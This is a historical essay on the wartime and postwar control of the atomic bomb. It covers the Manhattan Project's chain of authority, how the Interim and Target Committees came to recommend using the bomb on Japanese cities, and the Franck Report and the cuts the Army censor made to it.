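# The 1946 transfer of atomic energy from military to civilian political control

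## Who controlled the atomic bomb project during the war

Between 1942 and 1945 the US Army ran a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, that built the first atomic bombs. American aircraft dropped two of them on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The following summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians that took over on 1 January 1947. This change is usually called civilian control, which strictly means only that the people giving directions are not serving officers. They may or may not answer to elected officials, and the public may or may not be able to find out what they do. During the war, civilians already held many of the senior posts in the Manhattan Project and answered to an elected President, but almost nobody outside the project knew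 what it was for.

### The bomb and its scarce ingredient

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atoms, strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. An explosion requires a minimum amount of the material, the critical mass, to come together very fast, or the bomb fizzles. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the project, described two ways of doing this in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). The gun type fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. The implosion type surrounds a small sphere of plutonium with high explosives, which squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode.

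Fissionable material, meaning plutonium or uranium enriched in uranium-235, was the bottleneck in building a bomb. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so separating the two requires physical methods that rely on their slight difference in weight. One laboratory spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history (Gosling 1999). Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, where uranium sits in a pile of graphite for about three months while neutrons turn some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium.

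In April 1945, by Groves's figures, about 47,000 people operated the works in Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium, and another 32,000 were still building there. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, employed about 6,100. Groves expected to have only one uranium bomb by about 1 August and a second before the end of the year.

The fissionable material is also a tiny part of the finished weapon. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). The device of the same type tested in July 1945 held about 13½ pounds of plutonium, according to Groves's report on the test (quoted in Wellerstein, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). This core could be shipped and stored separately from the rest of the bomb. For the Hiroshima bomb, a warship took the gun and its uranium projectile to the Pacific island of Tinian, while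 three transport aircraft carried the other components (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*). It was therefore possible after the war to give the cores to one agency and the rest of the bomb to another.

### The chain of authority

President Franklin Roosevelt kept the largest questions for himself and a handful of advisers. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the government's wartime research agency, wrote to Roosevelt listing the men who dealt with general policy and international relations (Bush, 1942). They were Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall, the chemist James Conant, and Bush himself. Roosevelt did not share everything even with them. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, published in August 1945, that international relations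 were in the President's hands and that Bush handled liaison on technical matters only.

In June 1942 this group recommended greatly expanding the work and having the Army's Corps of Engineers build the plants. Roosevelt agreed. In September Stimson picked Groves to run the programme, and the advisers set up a Military Policy Committee to oversee him. Despite the committee's name, its chairman was a civilian, Bush, with Conant as his alternate. The other members were General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell, and Groves acted as executive officer. The committee was in charge of developing and manufacturing the bombs and, in the words of its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), "of the plans for their use as a weapon."

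Most of the Military Policy Committee's business was industrial. At one meeting in December 1942, the committee decided to build a uranium plant of 4,600 separating units, look for an isolated site for the plutonium process, and go ahead with a third method on a scale of 500 tanks (Military Policy Committee, 1942). It backed several methods because nobody knew which would work. Under the committee, Groves awarded the contracts and monitored the schedule. DuPont, a chemical company, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the two big uranium plants. The engineers who reviewed the programme in late 1942 wanted such firms to have full responsibility for progress and the authority to match. The laboratories determined which designs were physically possible. For example, the gun design would not work for plutonium, which emits neutrons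 spontaneously and would have fizzled before the two pieces met, so Los Alamos had to make the harder implosion design work.

### Political and managerial decisions

A managerial decision is a choice about how to carry out a task that someone else has set. A political decision is a choice about ends, or about which risks are acceptable, made by people who answer to the public for it. For example, engineers should judge which fuse, the mechanism that makes a falling bomb explode at a chosen height, is most reliable, but knowing about fuses gives them no better claim than anyone else to decide whether to drop the bomb on a city. The two decisions are connected, because the right height depends on what the attacker wants to destroy. Burr notes that when officers and scientists met as a Target Committee in May 1945, they discussed the height of detonation and the choice of cities at the same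 sessions.

The Military Policy Committee had mixed the two kinds of question long before that. According to its *Minutes of Meetings*, on 5 May 1943 the members discussed a cover story for Los Alamos, forecasts of heavy water production, patents and which naval officer would make a good engineer for the laboratory. The five men also discussed where to use the first bomb. Most favoured the Japanese fleet in Truk harbour, in the Pacific. Styer suggested Tokyo, but someone objected that the bomb should fall in water deep enough to prevent easy salvage if it failed to go off. The members preferred Japan to Germany as a target because the Japanese were less likely to learn from a dud. The recorded reasons all concern salvage. IEER, a research institute on energy and the environment, calls this the first targeting decision, which is a little strong because Groves wrote only of what "the general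 view appeared to be."

Members at the same meeting heard that the whole programme might cost roughly $850 million, about twice the estimate of five months before. They agreed not to tell their superiors yet because they thought, reasonably, that the figure was still too uncertain and might fall by August. As a result, the people entitled to ask whether the bomb was worth the money did not have the latest estimate.

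In its report of December 1942, the committee mentioned a very slight chance that the plutonium work could destroy all life over a large area of unknown size. It did so to explain why the government should cover the contractors against loss. A choice about the risk to everyone living near the plant therefore went up the chain of command as a request about contract terms, although the committee also wanted the plant somewhere isolated. The committee was more careful about foreign relations. It asked for clear instructions on exchanging information with the British, and wrote that it would do nothing about postwar international arrangements until the President told it what position to take.

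Control of the bomb also involved several separate powers. Groves and his contractors exercised the power to produce fissionable material and weapons, on a scale that Roosevelt had approved. During the war the Army had custody, the physical and legal possession of finished weapons or their cores. The President had use authority, the right to order the use of an atomic weapon, though he had promised in 1943 not to use one against a third country without British consent. Control also included the power to allow or forbid publication, and Roosevelt had personally ordered extraordinary secrecy. Different bodies could hold these powers, and the postwar arguments were largely about how to divide them.

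### What Congress and the Vice-President knew

By the end of March 1945 the project had spent $1,493 million, and Groves expected the total to reach about $1,950 million by the end of June. Congress had provided the money, but hardly any of its members knew what it was for. It came from two general headings in the Army's budget, one for the engineers and one for speeding up the production of equipment and supplies. To get the appropriations through without questions, Roosevelt allowed the War Department to tell seven of the 531 members of Congress the project's general purpose: four senators, the Speaker of the House and the House leaders of the two parties. When other members passed on enquiries from constituents, the War Department replied that military security prevented an answer, and Groves reported that the members had accepted this in every case he knew of. In April 1943 an Assistant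 Attorney General disclosed some details about Hanford in a letter to Washington state's delegation, and the committee took no action.

Marshall or Stimson brought reports to Roosevelt, and after he read them they went back to General Groves, who kept the only set. The press, under a voluntary code of censorship, avoided words such as "plutonium" and "fission." Wallace had belonged to the policy group from the start, but Harry Truman, who replaced him as Vice-President in January 1945, learned nothing of substance about the bomb until he became President.

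The project was therefore under political control in the sense that an elected President headed the chain of command. But voters could not judge a policy they had never heard of, and Congress could hardly question the spending when most of its members did not know what it was for.

### The warning of September 1944

Roosevelt sometimes left out his own experts as well. On 19 September 1944, at his home in Hyde Park, New York, he made a short secret agreement with the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, and showed it to none of his advisers. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), the two leaders rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They agreed to keep working together after the war and said that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against Japan.

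Three days later Roosevelt summoned Bush to the White House. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Bush did not know the subject beforehand. He found Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, in the room, and came away suspecting that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American monopoly and use it to police the peace. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he had told Stimson he was "much disturbed." The President seemed to have settled postwar atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied them, and to have thought the matter only part way through. Roosevelt was elected to make such political choices, and Bush was an appointed official objecting that he had not been consulted. But Roosevelt had decided in such secrecy that voters could not have held him accountable, and the only people in a position to point out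 a mistake were the ones he had not asked.

According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and Conant had already told Stimson that the government would have to release some information, since a free country could not keep the secret long. Stimson urged them to set out their case in full, which they did in a memorandum dated 30 September 1944. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* summarises their argument. The Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, so an American monopoly would not last, and trying to preserve one might set off a fatal arms competition. To prevent that, nations should freely exchange all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. Bush and Conant also warned that far more powerful hydrogen bombs might follow.

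Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. It tested its first in 1949, much closer to what Bush and Conant had expected. Their proposal for inspection is harder to judge, since it depended on Soviet consent that nobody had sought. Roosevelt never considered the proposal, because neither Bush nor Stimson sent it to him. Bush and Conant could not discuss the bomb in public, so they worked openly on rules for biological weapons. Their private aim was to test ideas they meant to recommend for the bomb, as Wellerstein describes in *Biological warfare Vannevar Bush's entering wedge* (2012).

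### The briefing of 25 April 1945

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Truman had his first full briefing on the bomb thirteen days later, when Stimson came to the White House and Groves entered by a back way to avoid the press. Wellerstein estimates that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Groves brought a 23-page report. By his own account, given more than a decade later, Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers."

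Stimson's paper was much shorter and dealt with the period after the war. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb. Cheaper methods would probably appear, and smaller nations or even groups might then build one in secret. He wrote that control would require inspection rights that no government had ever contemplated, and that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, had become a primary question of foreign relations. Much of this matches the memorandum of the previous September, so Truman received the substance of the warning that never reached Roosevelt.

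Groves wrote that the first gun-type bomb would be ready about 1 August and would need no full-scale test beforehand. The Air Force had organised and trained a special unit, whose first members were about to leave for their overseas base. Groves also wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." This is doubtful for the earliest years, when fear of a German bomb drove the work, but the committee's discussion of Truk supports it from 1943. Neither paper included a request for Truman to decide whether to use the bomb.

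Historians disagree about how much this left Truman to decide. According to Burr's summary, Martin Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz hold that Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States should use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's part "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb." The papers of 25 April fit Norris's description best. They gave Truman a timetable that would proceed unless he stopped it. Their only new proposal was a select committee to advise on policy, which Stimson set up in early May as the Interim Committee.

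## The Interim Committee and its advice to use the bomb, May and June 1945

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945, chaired it, and chose its members with Truman's approval. It was to last only until a permanent body took over. *The Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) lists seven members besides Stimson. George Harrison, Stimson's special assistant, chaired the committee when he was away. Ralph Bard was Under Secretary of the Navy, and William Clayton was an Assistant Secretary of State. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the physicist Karl Compton all held posts in the government's wartime research agency. James Byrnes, a South Carolina politician who became Secretary of State that July, was the President's personal representative.

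All eight were civilians and none held elected office. Bush and Conant had helped to run the project through the Military Policy Committee, so they were partly reviewing their own work. Byrnes was Truman's only representative on the committee. He had informally told Truman that the project existed soon after Truman took the oath, and the others presumably took his opinions as some guide to what Truman would accept.

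Four physicists, all leaders of the Manhattan Project, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. They were Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi, Karl Compton's brother Arthur, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. According to the museum, the committee created the panel partly to calm scientists who were uneasy about military use of the bomb. The four could tell their colleagues that the committee had met and given them "complete freedom to present their views on any phase of the subject."

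### What Stimson asked the committee to do

The committee's written remit was to study wartime controls and later publicity, and to recommend postwar policies for research, development and control, along with any laws they would need. It did not mention whether or how to use the bomb. R. Gordon Arneson, the committee's recording secretary, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990) that Stimson never asked the members for their opinion on use. Stimson thought that he and General Marshall should make that recommendation to the President. Arneson was speaking 44 years later, but he had kept the minutes, and his memory fits the written remit. The official history by OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, states that Stimson did charge the committee with recommending the proper wartime use of atomic weapons, but this describes what the committee ended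 up doing better than what he had asked it to do.

The committee's remit came close to assuming that the United States would use the bomb. Its work on publicity meant preparing the statements that the government would issue once the weapon was no longer secret, and by 25 May Stimson's aide Arthur Page was outlining one for the President. *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (Malloy, 2007), a study of how the Americans chose atomic targets, quotes this outline. Page wrote that the United States would pick a military target like a naval base "if possible," and that the blame for any wholesale killing of civilians would then fall on the Japanese leaders who had refused to surrender.

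The committee met eight times between 9 May and 19 July, according to the list of surviving notes in the Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*. The first three meetings were informal. On 31 May and 1 June, the members worked out their advice on using the bomb. Others had long been planning its use by then.

### How cities became the target

By the time Page wrote of a naval base, its builders had been designing the bomb for use against cities for more than a year. Malloy traces this to decisions at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. After the Military Policy Committee discussed the fleet at Truk in May 1943, officials in Washington hardly considered targets again until the spring of 1945. Meanwhile, the laboratory's Ordnance Division, under Navy Captain William Parsons, had to turn the physicists' calculations into a weapon an aircraft could deliver. By November 1943 it was designing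 five weapons, some to explode in the air and others under water.

Oppenheimer and two colleagues calculated that the blast from an explosion in the air would do very little damage to ships. An underwater explosion might damage ships up to two miles away, or only 300 yards away in a shallow harbour. The underwater bomb was also harder to design. In December 1943 Oppenheimer, who thought the division was pursuing too many designs, recommended postponing the underwater bomb. Parsons resisted briefly, then gave way. The two men apparently did not consult senior officials in Washington, who were pressing them for a working weapon as soon as possible.

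The bomb that remained was suited to attacking a city. An explosion well above the ground wrecks houses and light factories over a wide area but does much less damage to bunkers or warships. The aircraft had to drop the bomb from about 30,000 feet to escape, and from that height it could easily miss a small target. There would be too few bombs to keep trying. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the plan was to detonate the bomb at the height that would damage the most "dwellings and factories" beyond repair. By December the only question left for Parsons was which Japanese city to attack first.

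Groves knew about all of this. Conant heard estimates of the expected damage when he visited Los Alamos in the summer of 1944. Yet no serious discussion of targets followed in Washington. Some at the laboratory dissented. Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies, asked whether it might be best to demonstrate the first bomb over more or less uninhabited land. Parsons answered such proposals in September 1944, telling Groves that observers of a desert explosion would be intensely disappointed, because there would be no people and only sample buildings, and even the crater would be a let-down. Oppenheimer agreed with Parsons.

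Most historians have traced the choice of cities to the firebombing of Japan, but Malloy replies that Los Alamos had settled on cities before the firebombing began, and his dates support him. By the summer of 1945 American aircraft were burning down one Japanese city after another, and a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed as many as 100,000 people. These historians argue that American leaders had already accepted the mass killing of civilians, and that the atomic bomb only continued it. Malloy allows that the raids almost certainly made the plan easier to accept once it reached Washington.

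Malloy goes too far, however, in suggesting that the bomb's design left Stimson and Marshall with little alternative. In May 1945, a committee of scientists and officers studied the great arsenal at Kokura and concluded that a well-placed bomb would destroy the solid buildings directly underneath as well as flimsier ones further off. The bomb would still have killed many civilians in Kokura, but a crew could have aimed it at a weapons factory. Although the design made a city the easiest target, it did not require anyone to aim at the middle of one.

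### The Target Committee

The Target Committee, which Groves set up in April 1945 to recommend where to drop the bomb, studied Kokura. At its first meeting, on 27 April, the members decided to look for urban areas at least three miles across. Burr points out that they noted Hiroshima was the largest city not yet on the bombers' priority list.

The Target Committee was the military counterpart of the Interim Committee, but many of its members were civilians. *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) lists twelve people at the start of the second meeting, which began on 10 May in Oppenheimer's office. Four were officers and eight were scientists, including Oppenheimer.

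By then the group required a target to be important and within a large urban area, vulnerable to blast, and likely to escape ordinary bombing until August. Groves later explained that he wanted undamaged cities so that he could measure the bomb's effects accurately. The group ranked Kyoto first. It was the former capital, with a population of about a million, and the group thought its people "more highly intelligent" than others and so better able to appreciate the weapon. Hiroshima, ranked second, had an army depot and a port, and the hills nearby might focus the blast. Yokohama and the Kokura arsenal followed. The members also agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

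The members wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan, and a first use spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. The second aim was one of foreign policy, although the members did see some limit to their authority. They discussed bombing the Emperor's palace in Tokyo and decided that any such proposal should come from "authorities on military policy," but they recorded no similar doubt about Kyoto.

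On 28 May the Target Committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. Gosling gives four cities, adding Kokura, but Groves wrote of three targets two days later. Because the war plants in these cities were small and scattered around the outskirts, the members agreed not to aim at industrial areas and to try to place the first bomb in the centre of the city. They left the exact aiming point to the airmen at the base.

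### Stimson removes Kyoto

Neither Stimson nor Marshall knew of these conclusions when they met on 29 May. Marshall suggested using the bomb first against a purely military objective, such as a large naval installation. If that did not end the war, he said, the United States should name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave them before attacking. He worried about the "opprobrium" that careless use might bring. Stimson held similar views, and had written to Truman on 16 May that the rule of sparing civilians should apply, as far as possible, to any new weapon. Marshall's proposal was more specific than Stimson's, and it came from a serving officer, whereas civilian scientists had helped to plan the attack on the city centre.

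Stimson sent for Groves the next morning and learned which cities were on the list. Groves recalled, in an account quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that Stimson immediately said, "I don't want Kyoto bombed," then talked about its history as a centre of Japanese culture. Marshall joined them later. The same day Groves informed the Air Force that the two men had not approved the three targets, "particularly Kyoto." Malloy infers from this wording that they objected to more than Kyoto, which seems right. But when Groves showed Marshall a new list on 13 June, it still included Hiroshima and Niigata, with Kokura in place of Kyoto. Marshall preferred Kokura, probably because of its arsenal.

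Groves did not give up on Kyoto. In July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference, Groves persuaded Harrison to cable him asking to restore the city as the first choice. Stimson refused at once, and Nagasaki went on the target list instead.

Removing Kyoto was a political decision about what the United States should be willing to destroy. The Target Committee had ranked the city first for its size and for the effect on Japanese opinion. Stimson disputed neither point, but he overruled the list because he thought the city should survive. At a White House meeting on 18 June about the invasion of Japan, he likewise said he felt responsible to the President "more for political than for military considerations," according to the minutes in Teaching American History's *Chapter 23*. His intervention shows that a civilian could change the plan when he knew what was in it, but the change was narrow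 because the bombers would still be instructed to aim for the centre of whichever cities they attacked.

### The meeting of 31 May

The Interim Committee met in Stimson's office at ten o'clock the following morning, together with the Scientific Panel, Marshall and Groves. Stimson wanted the members to take a long view. He told them the bomb was more than a new weapon and was "a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe," as OSTI quotes him. Oppenheimer said that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Lawrence recommended building a large stockpile of bombs and material.

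Most of the morning's discussion was about the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer suggested that countries freely exchange information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Marshall went further and proposed inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test, due in July. According to Malloy, Byrnes dominated this part of the meeting, and Marshall's proposal was not adopted. The committee advised keeping the bomb secret until the attack on Japan, and Stimson took this advice to Truman on 6 June. The question of secrecy was clearly within the committee's remit, because it would affect any system of control after the war.

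During the lunch break, after Marshall had left for other business, the members talked informally about demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. Gosling credits the suggestion to Lawrence. Bush and Conant had raised the idea with Stimson the previous September but failed to interest him. The group now rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners of war into the area, and a demonstration would use up the shock of a new weapon. In a letter written that August, Lawrence recalled Oppenheimer and Groves arguing that the only worthwhile demonstration was an attack on a real target full of buildings.

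These reasons are not equally good. The Japanese could intercept the aircraft or move prisoners only if they knew the time and place in advance, so neither point counts against a demonstration outside Japan. A dud was possible in an attack on a city too, although a failure after a public announcement would have been more embarrassing. The loss of shock and the doubt that an explosion over empty ground would persuade anyone apply to every kind of demonstration. Those two objections might well have decided the matter after a full study, but the committee rejected the idea over lunch without making one.

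When the formal meeting resumed at a quarter past two, the members discussed various types of target at length. The notes are too sparse to show who argued for what. Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should try to make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested a vital war plant that employed many workers and was "closely surrounded by workers' houses," and Stimson agreed that this would be the most desirable target.

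Conant's formula allowed the members to think of the target as military, although the houses around the plant would have contained the workers' families. In Burr's summary, the historian Barton Bernstein calls it an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. It also contradicted the Target Committee's decision three days earlier to disregard the factories and aim for the middle of the city. Groves, who was at the meeting, knew of that decision, but Malloy has found no evidence that he corrected Stimson or Conant then or later. Marshall was still absent, and even Robert Newman, a historian who strongly defends the bombing, has conceded that the result might have been different if Marshall had stayed.

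On the same day that it offered the four physicists complete freedom to give their views, the committee also considered how to handle some of their colleagues, whom the notes call "undesirable scientists."

### The wording of 1 June

The committee met a group of industrialists the next day. Their evidence persuaded the members that the United States was between three and ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in building the plants needed to make bombs. A three-year lead would make any agreement on international control urgent, while a ten-year lead would leave time to see how the Soviet Union behaved. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

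Byrnes then proposed the committee's advice on using the bomb, according to the meeting's log in the encyclopaedia article *Interim Committee*. The members agreed to tell Stimson that their "present view" was that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning. They recognised that "the final selection of the target was essentially a military decision." Byrnes went straight from the meeting to brief Truman, so the President heard the advice from his own representative five days before Stimson reported to him.

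The last clause left the choice of city to the Army, and in practice the Army also chose the aiming point. Yet two days earlier Stimson had shown that he did not think the choice of city was essentially military. The aiming point was at least as important to the committee's purpose, because it determined whether the bomb would strike a war plant or a residential centre. The committee had stated a preference about the aiming point but had not arranged for anyone to report back on whether the plan complied. Airmen later chose a bridge in the middle of Hiroshima because it was easy to see from the air, and the big war plants on the outskirts survived largely undamaged.

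The committee was clearer in advising against any warning, although Marshall had wanted a record of warnings to protect the country's reputation. Gosling records that the committee confirmed its advice on 21 June, after the Scientific Panel had considered a protest from scientists in Chicago.

### Advice or endorsement

The Interim Committee arguably put the decision to use the bomb before civilians. Its eight members, all civilians, included the President's representative and officials from three departments. They heard from the scientists who knew most about the weapon, considered alternatives, and agreed on a recommendation. Roosevelt had consulted no such group before he made the Hyde Park agreement.

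Groves later gave a very different account. He said that Stimson had set up the committee "not so much to obtain its advice" as to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone, and that the decisions came from people "well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform." This cannot be the whole explanation. If Stimson had mainly wanted civilian cover for using the bomb, he would hardly have left the bomb's use out of the committee's written remit, and most of its work concerned the period after the war. The members were also less removed from men in uniform than Groves claimed, since he attended several of their meetings and argued against a demonstration.

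Groves gave a more accurate account of what the committee did for the plan to use the bomb. In his report of 23 April, before the committee existed, he described the weapon as a likely decisive factor in winning "the present war more quickly." Arthur Compton remembered that from the beginning it seemed "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used." The members never formally asked whether to use it. They approved a formula for the target, but the people planning the mission did not follow it. The committee had more influence over what to tell the Soviet Union, where it advised against a definite proposal Marshall had made.

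Stimson had changed the target list on his own authority as Secretary of War, without the committee. He could have used the same authority to insist on a military target, and Malloy suggests several reasons why he did not. The bomb was suited to attacking cities, Groves and Oppenheimer both wanted to use it on one, and Kyoto at least was safe. Stimson was also willing to believe that a factory surrounded by houses was mainly a military target.

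Stimson was still unsettled when he reported to Truman on 6 June. He said he wanted to hold the Air Force to precision bombing in Japan because he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities." He also feared that ordinary raids might destroy so much of Japan that the atomic bomb would lack "a fair background to show its strength." Truman laughed and said he understood. Truman was preparing to meet Stalin at Potsdam and, in Malloy's judgement, took little interest then in where the bomb would fall.

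## The Franck Report and the answer it received

On 2 June 1945, Arthur Compton briefed scientists in Chicago on the advice the Interim Committee had agreed the day before. Compton directed the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the part of the Manhattan Project that had proved a chain reaction possible and worked out how to make plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that most of the urgent work had since moved elsewhere, which left the Chicago scientists more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos. After the briefing they decided to write a "second opinion," according to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*.

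Seven people wrote the Franck Report. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a refugee from Germany, chaired the group. The others were the physicists Donald Hughes, Joyce Stearns and Leo Szilard, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, and J. J. Nickson, a medical doctor. Szilard, a Hungarian émigré, had drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of a bomb. By 1945 he had no operational part in the work, and Groves kept him under surveillance, as Burr notes. Rabinowitch drafted the report, but he later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on how the United States should use the bomb in Japan.

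They finished on 11 June, nine days after the briefing. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) ran to 16 pages as submitted and existed in six copies. The published versions differ from the original in important places.

### Why a surprise attack would defeat its purpose

The Franck Report first argued that secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for more than a few years, because the basic science was common knowledge. British scientists knew almost everything, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the main facts in 1940. In peacetime the project's own staff would scatter to colleges and continue working on related problems. Buying up the world's uranium would not preserve the monopoly either. Friendly powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very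 unlikely to lack large reserves.

The Franck Report argued that other countries would build bombs and that a bigger American arsenal would not protect American cities. An enemy who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in every major city in advance and set them off together. The only physical defence was to spread out the population and industry so thinly that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth attacking. The report acknowledged that this would be staggeringly difficult, and raised it mainly to show what the country would face without an international agreement.

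The Franck Report argued that an agreement would need real controls, and it outlined two. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make fissionable material on a large scale, though this would also rule out nuclear power stations. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors tracked every pound of uranium mined. Both schemes required governments to give up some sovereignty, which they would do only if they trusted one another.

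Up to this point the argument closely resembles the memorandum Bush and Conant had sent to Stimson the previous September. Franck and his colleagues went further, linking the prospects for an agreement to how the world first learned of the bomb. If the United States built the bomb in secret and used it without warning, they argued, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon. They compared the bomb to poison gas. The United States had stockpiled gas but not used it, and polls showed that Americans did not want to use it even to shorten the war against Japan.

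The Franck Report proposed setting off the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries would join in supervising it. The report allowed that the bomb might still be used on Japan afterwards, but only with the approval of the United Nations and of public opinion at home, and perhaps after an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or at least to evacuate the target area.

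### If no agreement was possible

The Franck Report argued that using the bomb at once was even less wise if international control was hopeless, though some might think the United States would then have nothing to lose. According to the report, the first explosion, wherever it took place, would start an unlimited arms race. If the race was coming anyway, the report argued, the United States should delay the start and use the time to extend its lead.

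This argument depended on a technical forecast. The existing plants relied on scarce uranium-235. Franck and colleagues expected the project to move on to a second stage, converting ordinary uranium and thorium, another heavy metal, into fissionable material. They expected this to provide a large stockpile within five or six years. Until then, other governments would have to decide whether to spend enormous sums on a weapon that might not work, unless an explosion showed them that it did.

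On this pessimistic view, even a demonstration might be a mistake, as the Franck Report acknowledged in its summary. The report also gave reasons against waiting. Congress might not pay for years of further work on a weapon nobody had seen. Enough might leak out to start the race regardless, and other countries would trust the United States less for having carried on in secret. These are serious difficulties, and waiting was hard to reconcile with the report's opening claim that secrecy could not last. The case for delay was also weaker than the scientists could have known, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos had already sent details of the bomb to Moscow.

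### How the forecasts fared

The Franck Report estimated that after the first demonstration other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Groves had expected the Soviets to take twenty years. Espionage helped the Soviet programme, so the report's estimate was partly lucky, but its reasoning was sound.

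The second forecast is harder to judge because the Franck Report did not define "drawing level". The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb comparable to the American design in November 1955, just over ten years after Hiroshima, but did not have as many nuclear weapons as the United States until the 1970s.

The original Franck Report badly underestimated the first bombs. It expected that "ten years hence" a bomb with perhaps 20 kilograms of active material might explode with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, which exploded two months later with less than a third of that material, had a force of about 21,000 tons by Burr's figure. The mistake affected the report's advice. It doubted that the first bombs, which it expected to be small and inefficient, would break Japan's will to resist when ordinary bombing had already reduced the country's largest cities to ashes. The edited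 text that later circulated as *The "Franck Report"* (1945) gives 20,000 tons as the force bombs could have "at present" and omits the doubt about Japan's will. These changes make Franck's committee seem better informed about the weapon than it was.

### Who should decide

The Franck Report said that the use of the first bombs should be weighed "not only by military authority, but by the highest political leadership of this country." It later added that the choice should not be left to "military tacticians alone," and in its last lines it called the matter a problem of long-range national policy. Ten days earlier, the Interim Committee had described the final selection of the target as essentially a military decision. The Chicago group was concerned with the larger choice of whether to attack without warning, which it considered political because the consequences for other countries' trust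 would last long after the war.

The Franck Report did not claim the decision for scientists or presume to speak with authority on national or international policy. The scientists spoke because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger while "the rest of mankind is unaware." Their knowledge gave them a claim to be heard but no right to settle the matter, and that claim would have lost most of its force if the public had also known about the bomb.

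A demonstration would also have ended the secrecy before anyone bombed a city. Franck and colleagues pointed out that the government could then take account of opinion at home and abroad before deciding whether to attack. The Interim Committee's plan gave voters no chance to form an opinion before the bomb was used. Even if a demonstration had not helped to make Japan surrender, it would have given the American public some part in the decision.

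### What the military censor removed

Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report in January 1946, while the Chicago scientists were campaigning over who should control atomic energy after the war. The following month the Manhattan Project required eight changes. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine Rabinowitch had helped found, printed the altered text in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and concluded that most of the cuts were political.

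Some of the censor's changes may have had a security motive. He removed references to thorium, probably because Groves was secretly trying to secure the world's supply of it. He also reduced the bomb's stated destructive power from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand times, perhaps because the larger number was a clue to the hydrogen bomb.

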